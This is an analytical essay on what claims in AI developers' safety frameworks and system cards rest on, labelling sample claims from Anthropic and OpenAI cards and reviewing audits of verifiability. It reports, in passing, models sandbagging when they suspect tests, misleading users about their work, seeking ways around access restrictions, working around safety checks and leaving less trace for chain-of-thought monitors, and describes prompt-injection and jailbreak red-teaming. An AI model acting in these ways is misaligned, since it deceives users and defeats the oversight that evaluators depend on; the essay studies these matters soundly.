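# What the claims in AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards rest on

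## The documents and the four labels

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, publish two kinds of document about the dangers of those models. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which severe risks it watches for, how it tests for them, and what it will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. In a system card (some developers say model card or model report), the developer describes the tests it ran on one model, the risks it sees, the safeguards it built, and its reasons for releasing the model.

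Developers write both the safety frameworks and the system cards, and their readers vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names regulators, investors, civil society groups and the businesses that build on a model as groups that can use scrutiny of these policies. Few of these readers can check a system card by repeating the work. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically publish scores, summaries and selected examples but leave out the material an independent researcher would need to rerun the tests. A reader deciding how far to trust a claim in a card therefore has to start by working out what the claim rests on.

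The system card descends from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record to accompany any trained model. They were mainly concerned about uneven performance, so they asked for test results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and sex, along with the model's intended uses. They also wrote example cards for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, widened the subject from models to the conduct of developers. They argued that outsiders could not tell whether companies followed their published ethics principles, and called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. Safety frameworks came later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,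 introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. Their agreement, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes the condition that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six signatories without one, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

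### How a framework governs a system card

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. METR found them in nine of the twelve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is fairly typical, sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research). A model counts as High in biology and chemistry, for instance, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

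Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model, each with a preset score that signals the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper testing, such as trials by human experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each area and its reasoning.

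The framework sets the thresholds and the procedure, and the developer reports in the system card where a particular model landed. OpenAI opens its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) by treating three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and all three as below High in self-improvement.

A formal conclusion of this kind is a risk determination, and it can change within weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI concluded it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for an unreleased model called Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after further evaluations, it believed Astra met that threshold. It released the model two days later and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections.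 OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the framework itself by mid-August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in its ninth version since September 2023, separates the company's overall risk assessment from the system card. Each new model still comes with a card, but the assessment goes into a Risk Report every three to six months. A card may therefore contain the test results but not the main argument about risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

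### Scores and verdicts

A claim is one statement that could be true or false, and a sentence often contains more than one. "The model scored 12% on the virology test and is safe to release" contains a test result and a judgment about safety, which need separate treatment because they are different kinds of claim.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call a claim descriptive if it gives a benchmark result, and normative if it asserts that a model is safe enough or adequately protected. Under their decision rule for scientific papers, a claim is normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues for a release decision, or argues that a threshold has been crossed or that safeguards are adequate. Even a 94% refusal rate is therefore normative if the paper uses it to justify a release. It is cleaner to label the refusal rate as a test result, however it is used, and to label the verdict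 on release separately, because no test can determine how much refusal is enough.

Developers can narrow this gap by setting a pass mark in advance, as OpenAI does with its automated tests. "The model scored below our mark" is then a descriptive claim, but "The model is below the High threshold" is still a verdict, because OpenAI treats the mark only as an indication. The difference matters because people act on verdicts. Vishwarupe and colleagues judge that reproducibility falls as the stakes of a claim rise, from high for ordinary machine-learning results to near zero for a model card's conclusion about systemic risk. They call this an "evidential inversion".

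### Four labels

A claim gets the label *measured* if it states the result of a test that the developer reports in the document. The criterion is whether repeating the test could confirm or contradict the claim without further reasoning. An invented example is "The model solved 37 of 80 hacking exercises."

A claim is *attested* when a named outside party has tested or reviewed the matter and confirms the claim. The reader needs the party's name and a statement in its own words that covers this specific claim, not just a related one. An attested claim might read, "The Alder Institute reviewed our logs and confirms, in the statement printed below, that no tester got past the filter."

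*Declared* claims rest on the developer's judgement or on its word about its own practice. The signs are a stated reason, a named person or body that made the decision, or a description of something the developer does and is in a position to know about. Both "Our safety committee concluded that the model falls below our threshold for biological weapons" and "We encrypt the model's files" are declared.

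The remaining claims are *unsupported*, meaning that the developer offers no test, reasoning, named decision-maker or outside party for them. "The model is safe for use in schools", standing alone, is an example. Adding "we believe" does not support the claim, because the developer is already the speaker of every sentence in its own card and the phrase gives no reason. Brundage and colleagues, borrowing a scheme from safety engineering in aviation, nuclear power and defence, would call this an assumption, a claim asserted as true without justification.

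The labeller searches the whole document before marking a claim "unsupported", because the evidence for a sentence in the summary may be in a table a hundred pages later. If a claim qualifies as both "measured" and "attested", for example because an outside laboratory has published the same score under its own name, the labeller marks it "attested" and notes the test.

### Hard cases

The most consequential sentence in a card is often a judgement the developer has drawn from several tests. The judgement is declared, with the tests noted. In the engineers' scheme that Brundage and colleagues describe, test results are evidence and an argument links them to the claim; here the verdict depends on the argument. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that a threshold determination "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling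 out one threshold for its model Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The label shows readers where two competent committees could reach different verdicts from the same scores without either misreading a number. It is not a criticism of developers for drawing conclusions from tests, which all science does. The note about tests lets readers of the tally distinguish a verdict supported by six reported experiments from one supported only by a committee's name.

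Another common case is a test that an outsider ran and the developer summarised. Everything depends on what the reader can see:

- If the outsider has published the finding, or the developer prints the outsider's own statement, the claim is attested.
- If there is no such statement but the developer describes the test and gives the result, the claim is measured. The test is third-party (someone independent of the developer produced it) and the account of it is first-party.
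- If the developer writes only that "outside experts raised no significant concerns", the claim is declared. The reader has the developer's word for what the experts thought, and experts who disagreed with the summary would have no visible place to say so.

A promise such as "We will test every model before release" gets no label, because nobody can call it true or false on the day of publication. The later statement, "We tested this model before release", can be true or false, and it is normally declared because it is the developer's word about its own practice. It could become attested. Anthropic, for example, undertakes to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept to the main procedural commitments in its policy, and a published finding from that reviewer would be enough. Brundage and colleagues did count promises as claims, and five of the six examples they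 list are promises about what a developer will or will not do. They wanted to hold developers to account over time, and promises are a natural starting point for that. Since frameworks consist largely of promises, the four labels apply mostly to system cards.

Claims that something was *not* found need care with the wording. "In 40 trials the model never copied itself to another server" is measured, provided the developer reports the trials. "The model cannot copy itself" is declared at best. It goes much further than the trial result, which depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. "We have seen no evidence that the model can copy itself", with no account of anyone having looked, is unsupported, because a developer that had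 run no tests could write it truthfully. "We cannot rule it out", OpenAI's position on Astra in August, sounds similar but is a judgement that the evidence is too thin for reassurance.

Developers sometimes redact the basis for a claim. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property, and Vishwarupe and colleagues note that key sections of the risk report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, remain redacted. If the developer indicates that there is evidence behind the redaction, the claim is labelled "declared", with a note that the basis is redacted, because the public has only the developer's word that the evidence exists and supports the claim.

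Such a claim becomes attested if an outsider who has read the full text publicly agrees with it. Anthropic's policy provides for reviewers of this kind, who receive a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and may publish their disagreements, including with the redactions. The company commits to a full review when a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a public reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request one. Otherwise, Anthropic describes comprehensive outside review as a practice it is working toward.

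### Basis, strength and truth

It is easy to slide from "measured" to "well supported" and from there to "true". The labels cover only what a claim rests on.

Support for claims with the same label varies widely in strength. A measured claim may rest on a fifteen-question quiz or on a controlled trial with several hundred participants. An attestation may follow three months of full access to the model or a single afternoon with a demonstration version. A declared claim may be backed by pages of careful argument or only by the name of a committee.

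A claim's label also doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A measured claim can be wrong because of a scoring error, but more often the number is right and people take it to show more than it does. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a clean test record may be weak evidence of how a model behaves after release. OpenAI lists the same problem among its research topics as "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety evaluation than it would under real conditions. A declared claim can be true even though the card contains no test of it, as when a head of security writes that nobody has stolen the model and nobody has. An unsupported claim may also be true, but the reader can't tell from the document.

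### The mismatch rate

The labels don't capture how a claim sounds, which also affects readers. "We judge the risk to be low" and "The risk is low" may rest on the same committee meeting, but the reader can tell only from the first that the claim is a judgement. Each claim therefore has two fields, one for its label and one for its wording. The wording field records whether the sentence reads as a finding, a judgement, or a report of the developer's own practice. A claim reads as a finding if someone who saw only that sentence would expect a test or an investigation behind it. This includes flat statements about what a model can do or does.

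A mismatch is a declared or unsupported claim worded as a finding, as if it were a test result. The mismatch rate is the share of claims worded as findings that are not backed by a reported test or attestation of the claim itself. A test of something related does not count.

The ten claims below come from an invented system card for an invented model, Heron. For claims 5, 6 and 8, the developer describes several tests elsewhere in the card and bases its argument on them.

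| | Claim | Reads as | Rests on | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heron solved 37 of 80 hacking exercises. | finding | measured | no |
| 2 | Heron refused 481 of 500 harmful requests. | finding | measured | no |
| 3 | In 40 trials Heron never copied itself to another server. | finding | measured | no |
| 4 | Heron keeps users' files private, as the Alder Institute confirms in its own report. | finding | attested | no |
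| 5 | Heron cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help. | finding | declared, tests noted | yes |
| 6 | Heron gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. | finding | declared, tests noted | yes |
| 7 | Heron does not deceive its users. | finding | unsupported | yes |
| 8 | Our safety committee judges the overall risk of release to be low. | judgement | declared, tests noted | no |
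| 9 | We believe Heron's benefits outweigh its risks. | judgement | unsupported | no |
| 10 | Only 30 of our employees can open Heron's files. | practice | declared | no |

Seven of the ten claims read as findings, and three of those seven lack a test or attestation of their own, a mismatch rate of 43%. The rate excludes the other three claims because nobody would mistake them for test results.

If the labeller uses a more lenient rule and counts judgements drawn from tests as measured, claims 5 and 6 are no longer mismatches. Only claim 7 remains, and the rate falls to 1/7, or 14%, even though the card hasn't changed. The strict count is the better default because claims 5 and 6 are the ones a release decision would depend on, and the lenient count hides the developer's own step from the scores to the verdict. The lenient count does avoid putting a conclusion that follows closely from several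 experiments in the same class as a bare assertion about deception, which seems unfair. A figure from either count is hard to interpret unless whoever publishes it also states which rule they used. With only seven claims, one changed label also moves the rate by 14 points.

The mismatch rate has a weakness that no counting rule will fix. If Heron's developer put "we believe" in front of claims 5, 6 and 7, they would read as judgements and drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. The rate would fall to 0/4, but the reader would have the same evidence as before. A mismatch rate therefore needs the tally of labels next to it. Heron's tally is three measured, one attested, four declared (three of them with tests noted) and two unsupported, and no rewording of the card would change it.

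## Two system cards labelled claim by claim

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a flagship model in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in more than 200 pages. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. In it, OpenAI mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

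The table labels sixteen claims, nearly all from the summaries that open the two cards, where many readers probably stop. Rows 1 to 9 are Anthropic's and rows 10 to 16 are OpenAI's. The claims about training data and in-house testing (8 and 9) come from the short introduction after Anthropic's summary. The prompt-injection figures (12) come from the body of OpenAI's card, because its summary gives the improvement without numbers. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. A jailbreak (5) is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

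| | Claim | Reads as | What the card offers | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On AI research: "we continue to assess the model's risk as low" | judgement | staff experience, tests, trend data | declared, tests noted | No test has "low" as its result. |
| 2 | "the model remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" | finding | mainly staff experience with the model | declared, tests noted; **mismatch** | The main basis is everyday use, not a test. |
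| 3 | METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment" | finding | METR's findings in its own words | declared, METR's text noted; **mismatch** | METR gives no risk rating. The developer makes the comparison. |
| 4 | On working around safety checks: "These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" | finding | automated monitoring of internal use | measured | A recount could contradict it. |
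| 5 | "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | finding | internal and outside attack tests | measured | It gives the outcome of a search that the card describes. |
| 6 | On manipulation: "scored within the range associated with our Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold" | finding | median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 | measured | The claim is the test result. |
| 7 | "we classify this result as inconclusive" | judgement | two stated reasons | declared, tests noted | It interprets the score. |
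| 8 | "We conduct due diligence on the training data we use" | practice | the developer's word | declared | It describes the developer's own conduct. |
| 9 | "The majority of evaluations … were run in-house" | practice | the developer's word | declared | It describes the developer's own conduct. |
| 10 | "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | finding | many tests and a simulation | declared, tests noted; **mismatch** | Somebody has to weigh the tests against each other. |
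| 11 | "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior" | finding | 34 flags against 73 | measured | A recount could contradict it. |
| 12 | On prompt injection: "robustness climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%" | finding | automated attacks on both models | measured | The claim is the test result. |
| 13 | "Astra is our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" | finding | benchmarks, supervised trials, outside tests | declared, tests noted; **mismatch** | The threshold needs interpreting. |
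| 14 | "We also took steps to secure our internal development and deployment" | practice | a list of controls | declared | The card has no test results or outside confirmation for them. |
| 15 | In simulated workplaces: "significantly less likely to perform misaligned and potentially destructive actions" | finding | rates of bad outcomes for each model | measured | The sentence names the test setting, and the card has the rates. |
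| 16 | "GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" | finding | tests on difficult conversations | declared, tests noted; **mismatch** | "Safer" reaches beyond the conversations tested. |

Six claims are measured and ten are declared. None is attested or unsupported. Eleven read as findings, and five of those (45%) are mismatches.

The sixteen passages were hand-picked to show a range of claims, so these counts can't be used to rank the two companies or estimate the rate for either card as a whole. They also don't show whether the cards for the later Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 follow the same pattern, or how Google DeepMind's reports compare.

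### How firm the labels are

Only one reader assigned these labels, and several could reasonably have been different. Some readers would call the METR claim "attested" because Anthropic quotes METR's findings directly. But METR wrote about what the model can do, and said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". The label here is "declared" because Anthropic, not METR, says those findings are consistent with Anthropic's own assessment.

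The jailbreak claim's label could change in the opposite direction, since Anthropic decides which jailbreaks count as critical. The prompt-injection label depends on which sentence the labeller picks. OpenAI writes in its summary that Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol. A strict reader would label that claim "declared", because it covers attacks nobody tried.

The mismatch rate is between 36% (4 of 11) and 64% (7 of 11), depending on those three decisions. Under the lenient rule, which counts judgements drawn from tests as measured, the rate is 9% (1 of 11), or zero if the reader accepts the tests supporting the one doubtful claim. That claim is that Mythos 5.1 is "well below" human researchers, and it is in doubt because Anthropic names its staff's daily use of the model, rather than a test, as the most significant factor.

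The percentage is therefore uncertain. The division between scores and verdicts is more reliable, because the low risk rating, the "inconclusive" classification and the Critical classification all count as declared under the strict rule, however the three borderline cases are labelled.

### How a judgement comes to read like a result

The simplest way to make a claim look measured is to put a number near it. OpenAI opens the third point of its summary with "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and then cites the simulation on more than 54,000 tasks. OpenAI counted one kind of flag on internal coding tasks, but a quick reader could easily conclude that it measured alignment on 54,000 tasks.

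Alignment, roughly whether a model does what its developers and users intend, covers much more than that. OpenAI also tested whether the models mislead users about their coding work, and Sol did so about four times as often as Astra. In another test, the models ran into access restrictions and similar warnings while doing office tasks. Sol looked for another way to finish the job in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of the results favour Astra, so "better aligned" is a reasonable judgement. It is a judgement because somebody had to decide how much each test matters and how to treat exceptions, such as Astra drawing more flags than Sol for searching for credentials in the simulation.

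The word "find" can similarly make a judgement sound like a research result. In the body of the card, OpenAI repeats its judgement as "we find that Astra is more aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it had "found" the model's level of misaligned behaviour to be low. An automated audit can produce a score, but calling that score "low" is a judgement. Anthropic also wrote that the level was similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, which is much closer to a plain reading of the scores.

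Developers also use "find" for real results, though, so the verb isn't a reliable warning sign. OpenAI uses it to report that Astra was less likely to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office tests (row 15), and the card includes the rates. Sol produced a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. The figures were 8.0% and 3.0% when OpenAI gave the models the instructions that tell a deployed agent when to ask for approval, which is the default for users. Astra did better in both set-ups, but the improvement was considerably smaller with the default instructions.

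Some comparisons have no stated measure. Anthropic's summary says its model is "well below the capability" of its researchers but doesn't specify which capability. The body addresses the narrower question of whether the model could replace those researchers, and Anthropic concludes that it "does not seem close to being able to fully substitute for" them, especially the senior ones. A model can be far from replacing a researcher and still outperform one on many separate tasks. Anthropic reports that recent models have passed the best human scores on many of its older automated research tests, which it no longer runs for this purpose, but a reader would probably not guess this from the summary alone.

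"Significantly" is a particular problem in this kind of comparison because a researcher may take it to mean that a difference is too large to be due to chance, while everyone else takes it to mean "a lot". OpenAI uses the word six times in its seven-point summary. In "we significantly strengthened our protections", it can only mean "a lot". Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI uses the statistical sense, for instance to explain that a small decline on one image test was not statistically significant. A reader of the summary cannot tell which sense applies in "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios".

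Card summaries and launch announcements also tend to leave out caveats that appear in the body of the card. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. In the card, OpenAI warns that the results "may be artificially inflated" because the model may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI sensibly built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, and Astra again did much better than Sol. But *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, gives the 100% score in its opening lines without the warning.

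The same post introduces Astra as the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world. OpenAI's alignment tests in the card compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models, so they can't show how it ranks against other companies' models. If this sentence had appeared in the card's summary, it would have been a good candidate for the "unsupported" label, which is missing from the table.

A smaller omission affects the claim of half as many flags. In the card's summary, OpenAI follows this claim with a sentence directing readers to the limitations of its alignment tests. On its main website, OpenAI makes the same claim without that sentence.

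Sometimes only a verb differs between the body and the summary. Anthropic monitors internal use for cases in which the model worked around safety checks. It writes in the body that it "saw" these in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model) "according to our automated offline pipeline", but in the summary that they "occurred" at that rate. The figure measures only what the monitor detected, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic has reason to take this difference seriously, since it acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. It also doesn't give the number of completions. If there were 10 million, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 1,000 cases.

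OpenAI states flatly that Astra has reached the Critical level, but the wording in the body is "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold". Unlike some other mismatches, this one doesn't flatter the developer, because the flat statement makes the model sound more dangerous. A model can meet the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it without giving it ideas. Astra broke into the official release of the browser after 41 hours in total. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to develop a working attack that turns limited access into higher privileges. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. Whether these results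 cover "many" systems is debatable, and OpenAI took the more cautious view that they do.

### Half as many flags

The claim about flags is one of the better-supported claims in either summary, but the body of the card shows how much the words "in a simulation" qualify it. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last step of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Another AI model simulated the software tools' replies. A monitoring model then graded each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

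Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), so "roughly half" is a fair description of the count. Neither received a level 4. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Other explanations for why Astra had fewer flags are harder to dismiss. One is that Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test more often. Its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. That weakens the explanation, although the check can't catch suspicions that a model never put into words.

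The monitor could also miss misbehaviour because it judges a model by its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Elsewhere in the same summary, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Astra could therefore have been flagged less often partly because its misbehaviour left less of a trace. The workplace tests are somewhat reassuring because they count outcomes such as unauthorised purchases, and Astra did better there too.

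OpenAI also cautions that the simulation is mainly a guide to risk inside the company, since its employees use Codex differently from the public. The claim is still labelled measured despite these caveats. A reader can mostly rely on the counts of 34 and 73 flags, but inferring "better aligned" from them is more doubtful.

### No critical jailbreak

Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence" of a critical jailbreak after several organisations had searched for jailbreaks. It reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. A second testing company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan, which builds automated attackers, tried 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two, both borderline. Anthropic's own automated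 attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against the previous Fable.

The claim covers only "critical" jailbreaks. Anthropic grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A critical jailbreak would be bad on all four counts, but one that falls well short of that can still matter.

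Trajectory Labs reported eleven possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted use and that six of the other ten had produced no working attack. In the remaining four, the testers got a working attack, but only with the help of a second, less capable AI model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little. The low severity of the four cases depends partly on that judgement.

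The null result is still informative, given the hours of testing and the number of independent teams. It supports the claim that skilled testers found no easy, general way past the safeguards in the time they had. Anthropic claims no more than this in the body, where it describes its safeguards as extremely difficult to break "though not impossible".

### Precise numbers and vague practices

Prompt-injection failures fell from 3.77% of attacks to 0.21%, about an eighteenfold drop. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra's resistance. Astra would be expected to do well against the kind of attacker it was trained to resist, so the claim is less firm than its precise figures make it look.

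Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks is a useful check. Over 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, roughly a threefold drop. The two tests aren't directly comparable, partly because the chance of failure grows with repeated attempts. A 0.21% chance becomes about 3% over 15 independent tries. Both tests show a clear improvement, but the size of the improvement differs.

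Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on a nearly identical version of the benchmark, also over 15 attempts, though the set-ups differ because Anthropic routes some requests to an older model. Both companies use the phrase "our most robust model to date", which compares a model only with others in its own family, not with another company's models.

By contrast, claims about a company's conduct rarely become mismatches, but some have very little content. Anthropic's "due diligence" sentence appears among specific statements about its web crawler, which follows website owners' instructions and does not access password-protected pages. The sentence itself does not specify any checks, so it is hard to see what would make it false.

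OpenAI's claim about internal security is more specific. It lists encryption of the model's files, stricter isolation, monitoring of every run in which Astra uses tools, and alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. In the body of the card, OpenAI adds that it paused work that did not meet the new rules and that it continuously runs automated tests of the barriers around its test environments, but it gives no results from those tests. There are good reasons not to publish the details of a security system. The claim is still labelled "declared", though it is specific enough that an auditor with access would know what to look for.

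### Unwelcome results and corrections

Both companies put unflattering material in their summaries. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and says it holds its judgement on biological weapons "with some uncertainty". A sentence or two of such wording removes the mismatch.

Anthropic's treatment of the manipulation test is a good example, even for readers who disagree with the conclusion. In the test, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran two simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage voters and one to inflame social divisions. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while Claude Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26.0. The Mythos scores fall in the range for Tier 2, the higher of Anthropic's two levels of concern.

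Anthropic gives two reasons for calling the result inconclusive. The first is that the test appears saturated, meaning that the model scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate levels of ability. This is a good reason to build a harder test, but a weak reason to doubt a high score. The second is that Claude simulated the targets. This reason is stronger, because Tier 2 partly concerns whether a model can win people's trust and permanently change their beliefs. The summary gives both reasons and states that the model scored within the Tier 2 range, so people who read only the summary can still debate whether the result is inconclusive. The scores and the definition of Tier 2 are in the body.

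Anthropic also checked its alignment chapter in an unusual way, by giving an older model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal discussions and asking it whether the draft was a fair account. The published review called the draft accurate but noted omissions, including two observations related to an incident described in the chapter. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe the observations. The review isn't an attestation, since the reviewer is Anthropic's own product, but it does point to omissions, which labels can't capture.

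Practice is also fairly good on corrections. OpenAI's card begins with a dated change log that has six entries between 9 and 29 September. On 9 September OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training Astra, and expanded its warning that finding no failures in a test does not establish reliability elsewhere. It also removed a comparison chart it considered confusing. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it ran the original evaluation with the wrong configuration. It repeated this notice beside the affected table, where readers who skip the log will still see it.

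Anthropic keeps similar records. In its September card, it discloses that Gray Swan had mislabelled some results in earlier cards, marking runs as "without thinking" when they had allowed the model to reason first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a change log dated two days after publication. One entry corrects the setting at which Fable 5 did best on a benchmark, from "max effort" to "high effort".

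That entry gives both the old and new versions. OpenAI's note on HealthBench gives only the new scores, so anyone who had quoted the original scores can learn from it that those scores were wrong but not how large the error was.

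## Audits of how many claims can be checked

Sixteen hand-picked claims can show how a judgement comes to read like a test result, but not how often this happens. Several research teams have examined larger samples of model cards, system cards and benchmark scores. Most of them asked whether an outsider could check what a developer had published, rather than what the claims rested on. A developer can run a test carefully and report the score accurately, but leave out the prompts an outsider would need to repeat it.

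### Counts of claims

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) tested whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only what the developer had released alongside each claim. It scored the claims on a six-field reproducibility rubric and found 21% directly verifiable.

The main failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. In the September cards, for example, Anthropic does not define "capability" and reports a monitoring rate without a total, and only OpenAI has the employee tasks.

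The 21% figure, about 13 of the 61 claims, is a rough estimate because the sample is small. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 13% to 33%. This interval uses a standard correction for small samples that adds two passes and two failures, which gives 15 out of 65, or 23.1%. The standard error is √(0.231 × 0.769 ÷ 65), or 0.052, and 1.96 times that is about 10 percentage points.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the claims as independent. Claims from one document tend to share faults, since a developer that withholds its prompts for one test usually withholds them for every test. The calculation also treats the claims as a random sample of what developers publish, but Chaudhury describes the audit only as a proof of concept.

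Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance* (2026), coded a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where companies and individuals share open models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many language models on common benchmarks. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the other 41.8% in between. Safety claims were rated lower, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

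Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure. This is almost exactly what the standard formula gives for 412 independent claims, so it probably doesn't account for similarities between claims from the same card. The gap between safety claims and the rest is also less certain than reporting it to one decimal place implies. If the sample had 100 safety claims, for instance, the margin of error on their 26.3% would be about nine points either way.

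The lower figure for safety claims fits the argument of Vishwarupe and colleagues that disclosure is weakest where a developer claims a model is safe enough, though they made no count of their own. But Mahule's sample is very different from the system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI. HELM is an outside evaluator, and anyone can download the models on Hugging Face and test them, so even a poorly documented claim about an open model may be easier to check than a well-documented claim about a closed one.

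Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, did use frontier system cards, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but they applied a more lenient standard. They called a claim "prompt-testable" if an outsider could write prompts whose answers would be relevant evidence, even without the developer's original test. They identified 56 safety claims in three areas (self-harm, violent content and bias) and judged 29 (51.8%) testable in this way. Most of the others concerned things a user can't observe, such as internal safeguards, or evaluations an outsider can't repeat.

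Moshood and colleagues compared the 29 testable claims with SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests, and found at least one relevant prompt for only 17. An outsider relying on that benchmark could therefore begin to test 30% of the original 56 claims. The share would probably be lower for the severe risks that safety frameworks cover, because useful prompts about biological weapons are dangerous to publish and the answers need expert graders.

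### Scores without their settings

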